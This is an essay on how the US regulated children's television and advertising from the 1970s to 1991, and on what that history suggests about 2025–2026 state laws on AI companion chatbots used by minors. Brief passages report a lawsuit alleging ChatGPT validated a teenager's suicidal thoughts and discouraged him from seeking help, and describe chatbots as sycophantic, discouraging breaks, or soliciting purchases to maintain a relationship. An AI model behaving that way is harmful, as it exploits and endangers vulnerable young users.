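# What the regulation of children's television and advertising teaches about AI companions used by minors

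## Companion chatbots, and who regulated children's television

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many sessions. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in much the same way. In 2025 and 2026, several US states passed laws on what these systems may do with minors (people under 18).

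US regulators had faced a related problem with television. In the early 1970s an advocacy group, Action for Children's Television, began pressing two federal agencies to ban or limit television advertising to children. Over the next five decades the agencies and Congress tried a ban, caps on advertising minutes, a requirement to air educational programs, blocking devices for parents and online age thresholds, and they later dropped or loosened several of these. With the early internet in mind, Curran and Richards (2000) argued in *The Regulation of Children's Advertising in the US* that each new medium reopens the question of how to balance protecting children against advertisers' right to free speech.

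### What counts as a companion chatbot

Most of the state laws have roughly the same scope as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. The bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system "with a natural language interface", meaning that people use it by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. Its replies must be "human-like" and adapt to what the user types or says, and the system must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The bill lists two signs of that capability: anthropomorphic, or human-seeming, features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

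SB 243 excludes three kinds of products: bots that a business uses only for customer service, internal research, productivity and similar purposes; video game characters that cannot talk about anything outside the game; and stand-alone voice speakers that neither keep up a relationship with the user nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

A general assistant can fall under the definition because of the word "capable". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that the test is what a system can do, whatever its maker built it for. An assistant that remembers earlier chats and will act as a friend when a user wants one probably qualifies. The exclusion for productivity tools is unlikely to help, since it covers bots with *only* those uses. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reached the same view in its analysis *SB 1119* (2026) and named ChatGPT and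 Gemini. The committee noted that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall past conversations and can be highly sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily.

California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help at home. A statute that covered only apps marketed as companions would not have applied to ChatGPT.

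Some state laws are broader. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction. New York's newest law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every chatbot on the market.

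### Age limits, behavior duties and engagement limits

Lawmakers have mostly proposed some mixture of these.

An age limit can apply to a whole product or only to some of its features. In New York, an operator (the company or person that makes the chatbot available) must check that a user is not a minor before providing any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features."

A behavior duty governs what a chatbot may say or do with a minor, or how the operator must test and design it. Adam's Law, as enacted, requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

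An engagement limit restricts how long a minor can use the product, or the features that prolong use and bring the user back. Adam's Law also has one, which by default allows a child one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Only a parent can change the setting.

The categories overlap in practice. Adam's Law also requires operators to take measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, a rule about behavior that is meant to limit engagement. New York's list of forbidden behaviors depends on an age check, so a 15-year-old who passes as an adult loses all of its protections.

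### The two agencies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had power over children's television because stations needed its license to broadcast in the United States. Since 1934, the law has required the FCC to grant and renew licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A station that ignored the agency's expectations about children's programs therefore risked trouble at renewal, even when those expectations appeared in a policy statement rather than a formal rule. The FCC had no similar power over the toy makers and cereal companies that bought the advertising, because they held no licenses.

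The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reach those companies. Its power comes from a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" rather than from licensing. Congress added the ban to the agency's founding statute in 1938, and it applies to most businesses. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. Under the modern test, even a truthful practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can bring a case against one company or write a rule for a whole industry.

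The phrase about avoiding injury is the part that bears on children. If a five-year-old cannot tell that a commercial is meant to sell something, the child cannot discount its claims, and the injury looks unavoidable. The obvious reply is that five-year-olds do not do the shopping and parents can say no.

The chatbot laws draw far more on the FTC's tradition than on the FCC's. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection statutes, many of which resemble the federal ban. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI in October 2026. New York's drafters also borrowed older wording from deception law. They forbid features that are "deceptive as to minors", and count an output as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

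### The main children's media rules, 1974 to 2019

*Food Advertising and Marketing Directed at Children and Adolescents in the US* contains a table of the first federal policies and later changes, from the broadcasters' voluntary guidelines on toy advertising in 1961 to the children's privacy law of 1998. Host selling is the use of a program's characters or presenters to sell products to the children watching. A program-length commercial is a program that advertises a product, such as a cartoon built around a toy line.

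| Year | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | FCC policy limits advertising in children's programs to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 at weekends, and bars host selling | **Repealed in part:** the FCC dropped the minute limits in 1984; the bar on host selling survives |
| 1978 | FTC proposes to ban or severely restrict television advertising to children | **Blocked:** Congress stepped in in 1980 and the FTC closed the matter in 1981 |
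| 1980 | Congress bars the FTC from resting such a rule on unfairness | In force |
| 1984 | FCC lifts its advertising limits and its restriction on program-length commercials | **Partly reversed** in 1990–91 |
| 1990 | Children's Television Act limits advertising to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends, and makes educational programs a factor in license renewal | In force, with a new definition of program-length commercial |
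| 1996 | Congress requires a blocking device, the V-chip, in new television sets | In force |
| 1996 | FCC sets a guideline of three hours of educational programs a week | **Weakened** in 2019 |
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental permission to collect data from children under 13 | In force |
| 2019 | FCC lets stations count more specials and short programs, and move some hours to secondary channels | In force |

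The measures that lasted are mostly the ones Congress wrote into statute. Those that agencies adopted on their own authority tended not to last, with the bar on host selling the main exception. The limits on advertising minutes returned only when Congress legislated, and the new weekend limit allowed one more minute than the old one. There are few cases, and the reasons differ among them, but they are relevant to chatbots because the rules for chatbots are already in state statutes. An agency with a new majority cannot drop those rules, but federal law can displace them and courts can strike them down.

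### The chatbot laws as they stand

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve state laws on September 1, 2026. California and New York have each since passed a second law. WashU Law lists exact start dates for four of the states whose laws begin in 2027.

| State | Law | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C (2025) | Already in force |
| California | SB 243 (2025) | January 1, 2026 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Already in force |
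| Oregon | SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 |
| Idaho | S 1297 | July 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | 2027 |
| *Since the count:* California | SB 1119, Adam's Law (signed September 10, 2026) | January 1, 2027; most duties July 1, 2027 |
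| *Since the count:* New York | S 9051-B (signed October 28, 2026) | January 1, 2027 |

Other tallies are higher, depending on how they define a chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had recorded nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. In an August version of the tracker, Gluck and Fryc (2026) listed sixteen enacted laws because they also included laws on chatbots for mental health and other uses.

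New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, but its 2025 law has no extra protections for minors. California's SB 243 was the first to include them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A newer New York law does not replace the 2025 one, so operators there will have to follow both.

On a plain reading of Adam's Law, children in California will have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. The law deletes SB 243's duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Nothing in the text delays that deletion beyond January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties start on July 1. SB 243's suicide and self-harm protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in place throughout.

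### How far the comparison with television holds

Both sets of rules exist because children's judgment is limited, but not quite in the same way. When the FTC proposed its rule in 1978, it argued that all advertising to young children is inherently unfair and deceptive, but the chatbot laws protect everyone under 18. A 16-year-old usually knows that a chatbot is a machine, though knowing this may not be much protection. The California committee quotes research describing users who respond socially to a system even though they are fully aware that it is not a person. We can therefore learn little about teenagers and chatbots from the television evidence on whether small children recognize a sales pitch, and a label that helps with one problem could do nothing for the other.

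The businesses also resemble each other. Commercial broadcasters sold children's attention to advertisers. Chatbot operators earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, advertising, so they also have reason to want users to return. The committee cites a 2026 study in *Science*, by Cheng and colleagues, in which people came to trust sycophantic AI more and to want more of it, which gives companies a motive to leave the flattery in. The incentive is less direct than it was in television. One more viewer cost a broadcaster nothing, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so an operator may lose money on a teenager who talks all night on a flat subscription. Advertising would strengthen the incentive, and Adam's Law allows operators to show children labeled advertisements that fit the conversation, as long as they don't use the child's personal information to target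 the ads.

Chatbot operators need no license, so regulators lack the power the FCC relied on with broadcasters. They also lack part of the legal argument for using it, since courts had allowed closer regulation of broadcasters because frequencies were scarce. States have looked for substitutes. SB 243 forbids operators to let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm. This resembles a license condition, but no official checks the protocol before launch. Otherwise, states rely mainly on penalties after a violation, which can reach up to $25,000 per violation in New York and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation in California.

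Outsiders could also monitor children's television, since everyone in the broadcast area saw the same programs and anyone with a stopwatch could time the ads during Saturday morning cartoons. Chatbot conversations are private, and much of what the public knows about the worst conversations comes from chat logs in lawsuits, after a death. Adam's Law is meant to make up for this by requiring independent audits, the first due by 2029. But operators only have to publish a high-level summary, and the attorney general must have cause to request the full report. The June 2026 draft that the committee analyzed would have required annual audits and given researchers a way to study anonymized audit data, but legislators removed both provisions before passage.

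Finally, a chatbot produces its output for one user at a time. A regulator who reviewed a cartoon episode had seen what every child would see. Chatbot testers can only sample the possible conversations, and the same system may behave well in the first ten minutes and badly in the third hour. This makes simple prohibitions harder to write. The FCC could bar host selling because programs and commercials were separate, so an official could see when a cartoon character from the program appeared in the commercial. A companion chatbot can play the character and make the sales pitch in the same conversation. The nearest equivalent in Adam's Law is a duty to take reasonable measures against a chatbot soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", which requires someone to read the conversation and judge how the request was framed.

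## The failed attempt to ban television advertising to young children, 1978 to 1981

In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to ban all commercials on television programs with enough young children in the audience. It closed the proceeding, which became known as "kidvid", in 1981 without adopting a rule, a year after Congress had taken away part of the authority behind it. The people involved have disagreed ever since about whether the ban failed because of politics or could never have worked as designed. A similar measure might survive under a friendlier Congress if the problem was politics, but not if it was the design.

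### From the petitions to the proposed rule

Three advocacy groups, Action for Children's Television, Consumers Union and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, petitioned the FTC to act. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) notes that the head of the Food and Drug Administration also urged the agency to act, because he worried about what heavily advertised sugary products did to teeth. The case therefore combined two complaints, that young children do not understand advertising and that much of what it sold them was bad for them.

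FTC staff set out the evidence in a 346-page report early in 1978. They put children's viewing at 20,000 or more television commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products. In April the agency formally proposed a rule with three parts:

- a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand its selling purpose, which at first meant children under eight
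- a ban on television advertising of the foods most dangerous to teeth, where a significant proportion of the audience was aged eight to eleven
- health or nutrition messages, at the advertisers' expense, to balance the advertising of other sugared foods to those older children

The agency also asked for comments on milder measures, such as limiting the number of advertisements and restricting particular selling techniques. Westen, who had run the proceeding as the FTC's deputy director for consumer protection, wrote in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that these got much less attention.

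### Unfairness and deception in 1978

The staff argued that advertising to young children was both unfair and deceptive.

In the 1970s the FTC used a looser test of unfairness than the modern one, under which officials consider whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, traces the older test to a 1964 FTC rule on cigarette warnings. Officials asked whether a practice offended public policy, was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and caused substantial injury. The Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 1972. Three years later Congress spelled out the FTC's power to make rules for whole industries, and the agency began proposing many of them.

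Under the public policy criterion, the staff could cite many existing legal protections for children. Minors can back out of contracts, and homeowners are legally expected to fence their swimming pools because small children will not see the danger. The staff presented an advertising ban as one more such protection. Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC, took the same view in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), describing the case as a conservative extension of the common law's old limits on exploiting minors for money.

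The argument from deception was narrower. A seller can deceive people by leaving out something important, even if every statement in the advertisement is true. The FTC had once acted against advertisers who dressed actors in white coats and stethoscopes, because viewers would assume that real doctors recommended the product. Westen's team reasoned that any advertisement, however accurate, deceives a four-year-old, because a child that young does not know the most important fact about it, which is that it is an advertisement.

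Westen called deception a key legal basis of the proposal. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The “kid vid” crusade*, argued instead that the FTC relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, when it could have relied on deception, a well-established standard with tighter limits. The proposal used both theories, so the disagreement is about emphasis. The emphasis mattered because Congress later took away the FTC's authority to use unfairness but left its authority over deception in place.

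### When children understand that an advertisement is selling something

Children learn to tell a commercial from a program before they understand why the commercial is there. Psychologists told the FTC that many children aged three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Somewhat older children said they knew the difference, but when researchers pressed them, they explained that a commercial is funnier than a program, which showed that they had noticed its style but not its purpose. Westen estimated that children come to understand the commercial motive sometime between the ages of six and eight.

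The hearings largely confirmed this part of the case. In 1981 the staff concluded that children of six and under trust television advertising indiscriminately and do not understand that it is biased toward the product. The staff acknowledged that young children grasp some aspects of advertising, even though they can't properly evaluate it. They also lowered the age line from under eight to six and under. That made the finding easier to defend, but it shrank the group the ban was meant to protect, which was already a small part of most audiences.

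Westen answered the objection that parents do the shopping by asking why, if parents make the decisions, the industry spends $15 billion a year advertising to children. The spending is good evidence that children influence what their parents buy. It is weaker evidence of harm, since a parent who gives in to a request for cereal has still made a choice, and a parent who refuses has only had an argument with the child. Westen's deeper objection was that it is morally wrong to deceive a child, even one whose parents make the buying decisions.

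### Why the ban would have missed most young children

In 1978, a television station sent the same broadcast to everyone watching, so the FTC could keep advertisements away from young children only by banning them from whole programs. It therefore had to decide how many young children an audience must contain before the ban applied.

Suppose 5 million people watch a program and 1 million of them, or 20%, are under eight. If the ban applies only when young children make up at least 30% of the audience, the program keeps its advertisements and all 1 million young children go on seeing them. Lowering the threshold to 20% would remove the advertisements for those children, but also for 4 million older viewers, most of whom know what an advertisement is. No threshold can separate the two groups, because they are watching the same broadcast.

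More generally, if the ban applies once young children make up a share *t* of the audience, up to (1 − *t*)/*t* older viewers lose the advertisement for each young child protected from it. Lowering the threshold protects more children but raises that limit.

The staff then looked at real audience data, this time counting children aged two to six. The table shows the staff's counts, as Beales reports them, alongside the invented program.

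| Ban starts when young children are | The example program | Older viewers affected per young child, at most | Network programs the ban would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the audience | Keeps its advertisements | 1 | 1 (*Captain Kangaroo*) |
| 30% of the audience | Keeps its advertisements | 2.3 | 1 (*Captain Kangaroo*) |
| 20% of the audience | Loses its advertisements | 4 | 24 |

*Captain Kangaroo* was a widely praised program for small children, and probably the one whose funding the petitioners least wanted to cut. Most of the 24 programs that met the 20% threshold ran on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing. Even a ban on all weekend-morning advertising would have left about 87% of young children's viewing unchanged.

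The legal case for the ban was that young children could not understand advertising, but up to four-fifths of the viewers it would affect were older and could understand it. In 1976, the Supreme Court had begun to give commercial speech some protection under the First Amendment. Advertising also paid for the programs, so a network that attracted five-year-olds would have lost revenue, and it could have escaped the ban by making the program appeal to older children. Westen privately thought that the FCC could make stations carry children's programs without advertising, but the FTC could not promise that another agency would do so.

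The staff considered other ways to define the ban. One was to ban advertisements "aimed at" young children, but the staff did not know whether to judge this by the advertiser's intent or by the advertisement's effect. An advertisement that appeals to a six-year-old also usually appeals to a nine-year-old. Another was to ban advertising during programs aimed at young children, but the staff found that the program most popular with young children was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for the whole family. Warnings would not have helped either, because children too young to understand an advertisement would not understand a warning about it.

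General-purpose chatbots also have users of all ages, though an operator can treat each user differently if it knows who is a child.

### Sugar, teeth and raisins

The proposals for older children failed for different reasons. To ban advertising for the foods that cause the most tooth decay, the FTC needed a list of those foods, and dental researchers did not agree on how to make one. Sugar content was a poor guide because decay also depends on how often people eat a food and how long it sticks to their teeth. Dried fruit was worse than many sweets. Beales noted that a ban based on decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed advertisements for soda. Westen remembered potato chips as one of the worst foods. He also remembered a Swedish study in which people who ate more chocolate had less decay.

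To justify the health messages, the FTC instead had to show that advertisements for products such as soft drinks gave children lasting false ideas about nutrition, which the messages would then correct. Westen believed the advertisements did this, but the record did not establish it. The staff also found little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugared food in total.

Beales also pointed out that the share of children aged 6 to 17 with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% around 1978 to 55% two decades later, without any ban. He credited fluoridated water and better dental care, among other things. The figures show that advertising was not the main obstacle to healthier teeth, but not whether a ban would have helped a little more.

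### Congress and the "national nanny"

By the time the staff had worked through all this, the proceeding had lost most of its political support. On March 1, 1978, before the formal proposal appeared, *The Washington Post* called the plan "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny" in an editorial. It said the real aim was to protect children from their parents' weaknesses and parents from their children's whining, which it considered a job for a governess.

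The editorial was much more damaging because the *Post* usually supported an active FTC. An advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk, with some delight, that it had come "not from our guys but from their guy." Pertschuk had assumed that few members of Congress would side with the makers of junk food against the American family. After the editorial, opponents could say they were the ones defending the family, against officials who wanted to take over the parents' job.

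The affected industries also raised $16 million to fight the rule, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget, and their chief lobbyist told Pertschuk of a meeting with representatives of 32 companies and associations. Westen later thought that putting all the remedies into one proceeding had been a mistake because it united every possible opponent. Makers of cereal, candy and toys joined the sugar industry and the broadcasters. Farmers joined because sweetened cereals contained their wheat. Cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children on television, joined because they expected to be the next target.

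In 1978 a federal district judge disqualified Pertschuk from the proceeding for bias, after he spoke bluntly in public about children's advertising. Mnookin and Foote quote him as saying that the FTC had acted out of a "conviction" that such advertising is "inherently unfair", and advertisers understandably doubted that he would listen to them. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1979 because, in Westen's summary, he had only been informing the public about an important proceeding. Pertschuk withdrew anyway to preserve the appearance of fairness, leaving four commissioners to vote.

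Children's advertising was also only one of many grievances against the FTC. It proposed more than two dozen industry-wide rules between 1971 and 1980, and annoyed funeral directors, used-car dealers, doctors and lawyers, who had influence in every congressional district. One normally friendly member of Congress told Pertschuk he could not help with a rule on funeral prices because a funeral director had been his campaign treasurer for ten years. Pertschuk admitted that he had made things worse by neglecting Congress. He took nearly a year to call on one member of the House subcommittee that controlled his budget. A writer in the magazine Regulation (1980) thought few regulators had been clumsier.

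In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 then barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. Congress also gave itself a veto over new FTC rules, but the Supreme Court found the veto unconstitutional in 1983.

Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November and appointed a chairman who opposed the proceeding. Westen recalled that by March 1981 there were no longer enough votes for a rule. At the end of that month, the staff recommended ending the proceeding. They called advertising to children "a legitimate cause for public concern" but saw no "workable solutions" that the FTC could put into a rule. The commissioners agreed in the autumn. Westen described the staff's final report as a message in a bottle for anyone who wanted to try again. The staff also left behind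 more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts.

### Overreach, lobbying or an unworkable remedy

Beales, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection in 2004, thought the agency had overreached and that Congress had responded to this more than to skilled lobbying. He pointed out that the FTC's successful children's cases involved things parents could not control. In the early 1990s, for example, it acted against companies whose television advertisements told children to telephone Santa Claus or Popeye, at about $2 for the first minute, and parents found out when the bill arrived. By contrast, parents can refuse to buy cereal. The distinction is sensible, but his evidence for it fits 1978 less well than 2004. He argued that parents by then had video recorders, cable and plenty of programs without commercials. His own figures show that in 1980 only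 1% of households had a video recorder and 20% had cable, so parents in 1978 could do little about the advertisements except turn off the set.

Pertschuk mainly blamed business lobbying, along with his own political misjudgment. The best support for this is that nearly every major FTC case or rule that had upset an industry drew a vote to stop it from at least one committee or chamber of Congress. Most of these had nothing to do with children, so overreach in the children's advertising proposal does not explain votes such as those to protect funeral directors. Still, Pertschuk conceded that, of all the charges against the agency, the charge that it was acting as a "national nanny" was at least arguable.

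Mnookin and Foote's point about unfairness helps explain why Congress responded as it did, since an agency that can ban whatever it finds "unscrupulous" makes every industry nervous. But they were writing in 1980, before the outcome was known. In 1981 the FTC could still have based a rule on deception, and its staff still believed that very young children could not properly understand advertising. The staff dropped the ban because they could not find a version that worked. A firmer legal theory would not have solved that problem, which depended on who watched programs such as *Captain Kangaroo*.

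Westen, who had more reason than most to blame his opponents, thought the FTC stopped mainly for political reasons but also had hard problems of substance that it was "not quite able to solve." MacLeod and his co-authors put more weight on substance. They compared the two staff reports and found real changes of mind. In 1978 the staff thought the commissioners could draw an imperfect but acceptable line around young audiences, and by 1981 they thought no such line existed. MacLeod and his co-authors also noted that the final report contains no sign of a political motive, but this is weak evidence because civil servants seldom give an election result as their reason. The dates are better evidence. Beales cites two analyses from November 1978, one of them his own, of where children saw television advertising, so work on the audience question began well before Congress passed the 1980 Act or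 Reagan won.

Politics therefore seems to explain when and how the proceeding ended, and why it damaged the agency so badly. It does not explain why the central proposal failed. Even with five willing commissioners and full legal authority, the FTC would have had to choose between a ban that covered one program and a ban that mostly affected people who did not need it. A milder limit on the number of advertisements would have burdened older viewers less, and the FTC might have achieved something if it had proposed that alone. Some governments outside the United States did ban advertising to children, and their bans lasted.

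### What the FTC still cannot do

The 1980 statute bars the FTC from basing any rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in "any substantially similar proceeding", on a finding that such advertising is unfair. Congress also later wrote into law the stricter modern test of unfairness, which the FTC had drawn up in 1980 while trying to save its authority. Under that test, public policy can no longer be the main reason for calling a practice unfair, so the staff's arguments about contracts and swimming pools would count for much less today.

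The prohibition covers only rules based on unfairness. The FTC can still act against deceptive advertising, and it can bring unfairness cases against individual companies, as it did over the telephone calls to Popeye. Congress can also order a rule, as it did in a 1992 statute on pay-per-call telephone services. The FTC then banned advertising those services to children under 12, with an exception for educational ones.

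The prohibition probably matters less for companion chatbots than one might expect. A rule about advertisements that a chatbot shows to young children could well count as "substantially similar", but a rule against a chatbot encouraging a child to hide suicidal thoughts would not be about advertising. The FTC would still have to prove substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid, and its older safety cases would help somewhat. In the 1970s it challenged a rice commercial that showed a young child cooking without an adult, and a doll commercial in which a girl used an electric hairdryer beside a sink full of water. In both cases the agency objected that a child might copy what they saw.

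Legal authority was only part of the problem, though, and critics still use the 1978 nickname "National Nanny." The Wall Street Journal's *Return of the National Nanny* (2022) warned against a new round of FTC rulemaking. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applied the label to a proposed FTC policy that treats undisclosed "steering" of a chatbot's answers as deceptive. That proposal is not about children and does not rely on the FTC's unfairness authority.

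### The inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC has so far chosen to study the companion chatbot market. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to hand over information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC (2025) asked how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce their age limits, and use personal information from conversations. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose.

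The FTC has not yet published a report from the study. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that he expected to release one "sometime next year", which would be faster than the five years or so he said such studies usually take. He hoped it would give Congress and the states better evidence than anecdotes and notorious cases. He also wanted to understand the market before suing anyone in it, and planned to base lawsuits on established ideas of deception and unfairness.

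The FTC is being more cautious than it was in 1978, when it proposed its remedy before testing it against the audience data. As a result, California and New York wrote their newest laws without the FTC's findings. The industry is also changing while the FTC studies it, which Ferguson had said he wanted to avoid. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is now in bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general have asked for protections for children in any sale. They fear that a buyer could lift the limits the company had voluntarily placed on what minors could do on the service.

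Some members of Congress want the FTC to act sooner on chatbot toys for young children. In March, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released a letter to Ferguson that supported the study and urged him to use his full authority against toymakers that break the law when selling these toys. The signers objected that sellers advertise the toys as educational without evidence. An ordinary deception case could address that claim, since it is aimed at the parents who pay. The children who play with these toys are about as young as those the FTC tried to protect in 1978, and the toys have few older users, whereas television programs also had older viewers.

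## Limits on advertising minutes, and programs made to sell toys

The FCC took a milder approach than the FTC. From 1974 it expected television stations to limit the minutes of advertising in children's programs and to keep advertisements separate from the programs. Stations have mostly kept to the time limits. Separation proved harder to enforce because in the 1980s toy companies began making programs that served as advertisements for their toys.

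### The limits of 1974

Action for Children's Television had asked for much more. In February 1970 it petitioned the FCC to ban all advertising from children's programs and require every station to show at least 14 hours of such programs a week. The public sent more than 100,000 comments, and broadcasters, apparently hoping to avoid a rule, began tightening their own voluntary code. According to *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, the National Association of Broadcasters agreed to new limits in June 1974, after its officials met privately with the FCC's chairman. The code had allowed 16 minutes an hour of "non-program material" before 1972. By 1976, stations that followed it would show no more than 9.5 minutes an hour in weekend children's programs and 12 on weekdays.

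That October the FCC endorsed these figures in a policy statement but did not make them a rule. A station that exceeded them could expect questions when its license came up for renewal. The FCC also told stations to stop host selling and to mark clearly where a program ended and a commercial began, because very young children could not tell the two apart. It refused to ban advertising altogether, reasoning that advertising paid for the programs. Action for Children's Television sued unsuccessfully, complaining among other things that the FCC had settled the matter with the industry in private.

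Stations seem to have respected the limits. Weintraub (1988), in *The Protection of Commercial Speech and the Regulation of Children's Television*, reports that an FCC task force reviewed the policy in 1979 and found that stations had met the advertising guidelines but had not followed those on children's programs. Both sets of guidelines came from the same policy statement and applied to the same stations, but the FCC had endorsed a numerical limit on advertising and asked only for "a meaningful effort" on educational programs. Action for Children's Television disputed the industry's compliance figures, so the difference in compliance may have been smaller than the task force believed.

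### The repeal and the argument from the market

The limits depended on the broadcasters' code, which ended because of an antitrust suit. The Justice Department sued the broadcasters' association in 1979 because competitors who agree to restrict advertising time can push up its price. A judge found one provision illegal, a ban on advertising two products in a commercial shorter than a minute. In 1982 the association settled by giving up the whole code. Action for Children's Television asked the court to save the parts about children, but the judge declined, saying competition would encourage individual stations to show restraint.

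In August 1984 the FCC dropped all its numerical limits on television advertising. It reasoned that if stations showed too many commercials, "the viewers will not watch and the advertisers will not buy time." This may be true of adults, who find commercials annoying and can change the channel. It is much less convincing for a four-year-old who does not know that a commercial is an interruption. The FCC had adopted the limits in 1974 to protect such children.

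The 1984 decision did not mention the children's limits. Even the broadcasters' association, which supported the repeal, had to ask whether they were gone. In 1986 the FCC confirmed in two sentences that they were, citing its general move away from numerical guidelines and the importance of advertising in paying for children's programs.

The D.C. Circuit's *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (1987) held that this explanation was inadequate. Judge Kenneth Starr wrote that the FCC had "suddenly embraced what had theretofore been an unthinkable bureaucratic conclusion", that the market restrained advertising to children. Peggy Charren, who led Action for Children's Television, told reporters that "we won so big" that the FCC would have to bring the limits back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Told to Review Rules on Children's TV Shows*. But the court had only ordered the FCC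 to explain itself better, and an agency can often satisfy such an order by justifying the same decision at greater length. The FCC opened a new inquiry instead.

In 1988 Congress passed a bill that limited advertising in children's programs to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. The House vote was 328 to 78, and the Senate agreed by voice vote. President Reagan blocked the bill with a pocket veto, leaving it unsigned after Congress had adjourned. The Children's Television Act of 1990 set the same limits, which still apply to programs made for children of 12 and under.

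The Act's weekend limit allows one more minute than the old broadcasters' code did, and it also applies to less material. The code counted all non-program material, while the Act counts only "commercial matter". The FCC did not decide to include promotions for other television programs in that category until 2004.

### Cartoons built around toys

To enforce any such limit, officials have to know which minutes are advertising. They had trouble with this as early as 1969, when ABC began a two-season run of *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon about a high school racing club that shared its name with Mattel's toy cars. Other toy companies, including Topper, complained that the show was a thirty-minute commercial. According to Wikipedia's *Hot Wheels (TV series)*, the FCC ordered stations to log part of it as advertising.

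In 1974 the FCC described a program-length commercial as a program "interwoven with, and in essence auxiliary to, the sponsor's advertising", according to the University of Oregon's *Program-Length Commercials*. To apply this definition, officials had to judge a program's purpose. In October 1983 Action for Children's Television asked them to do so for *Pac-Man*, *Dungeons and Dragons* and *Smurfs* (Currence, 1983). The next year the FCC dropped its restriction on program-length commercials for children's programs.

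By the late 1980s there were about 75 children's programs based on toys, according to a press estimate that Weintraub cites. Toy companies had long made toys of popular television characters, but now they were commissioning programs about toys they already sold. Multinational Monitor (1987) found that the company producing *G.I. Joe* belonged to the advertising agency of the toys' maker, Hasbro, and that a Mattel subsidiary distributed *Captain Power*. At least one toy company gave a station programs in return for commercial time, and the station did not tell viewers who had supplied them. Some programs sent inaudible signals to a $35 to $45 toy that children used to shoot at targets on the screen.

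Many of the cartoons made to sell toys appeared after 1984, when stations could sell as much advertising time as they liked, so avoiding limits on minutes doesn't explain them very well. A cartoon was a better advertisement than a commercial because it showed the toy in use for half an hour and gave children stories to act out with it. Stations also got programs to fill their schedules.

### The definition of 1991

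The 1988 bill originally covered program-length commercials. Its sponsors took them out because of what Representative Edward Markey called "difficult definitional determinations", which he thought the FCC and the courts might handle better. The 1990 Act required the FCC to define them.

The FCC defined a program-length commercial as "a program associated with a product in which commercials for ...". Education Week (1990) reported that the proposed wording dismayed children's television advocates, who had wanted shows such as *G.I. Joe* and *ThunderCats* to count as advertising. Under the FCC's definition, a toy-based cartoon counts only if a commercial for the same toy runs during it or is separated from it by less than 60 seconds of unrelated material.

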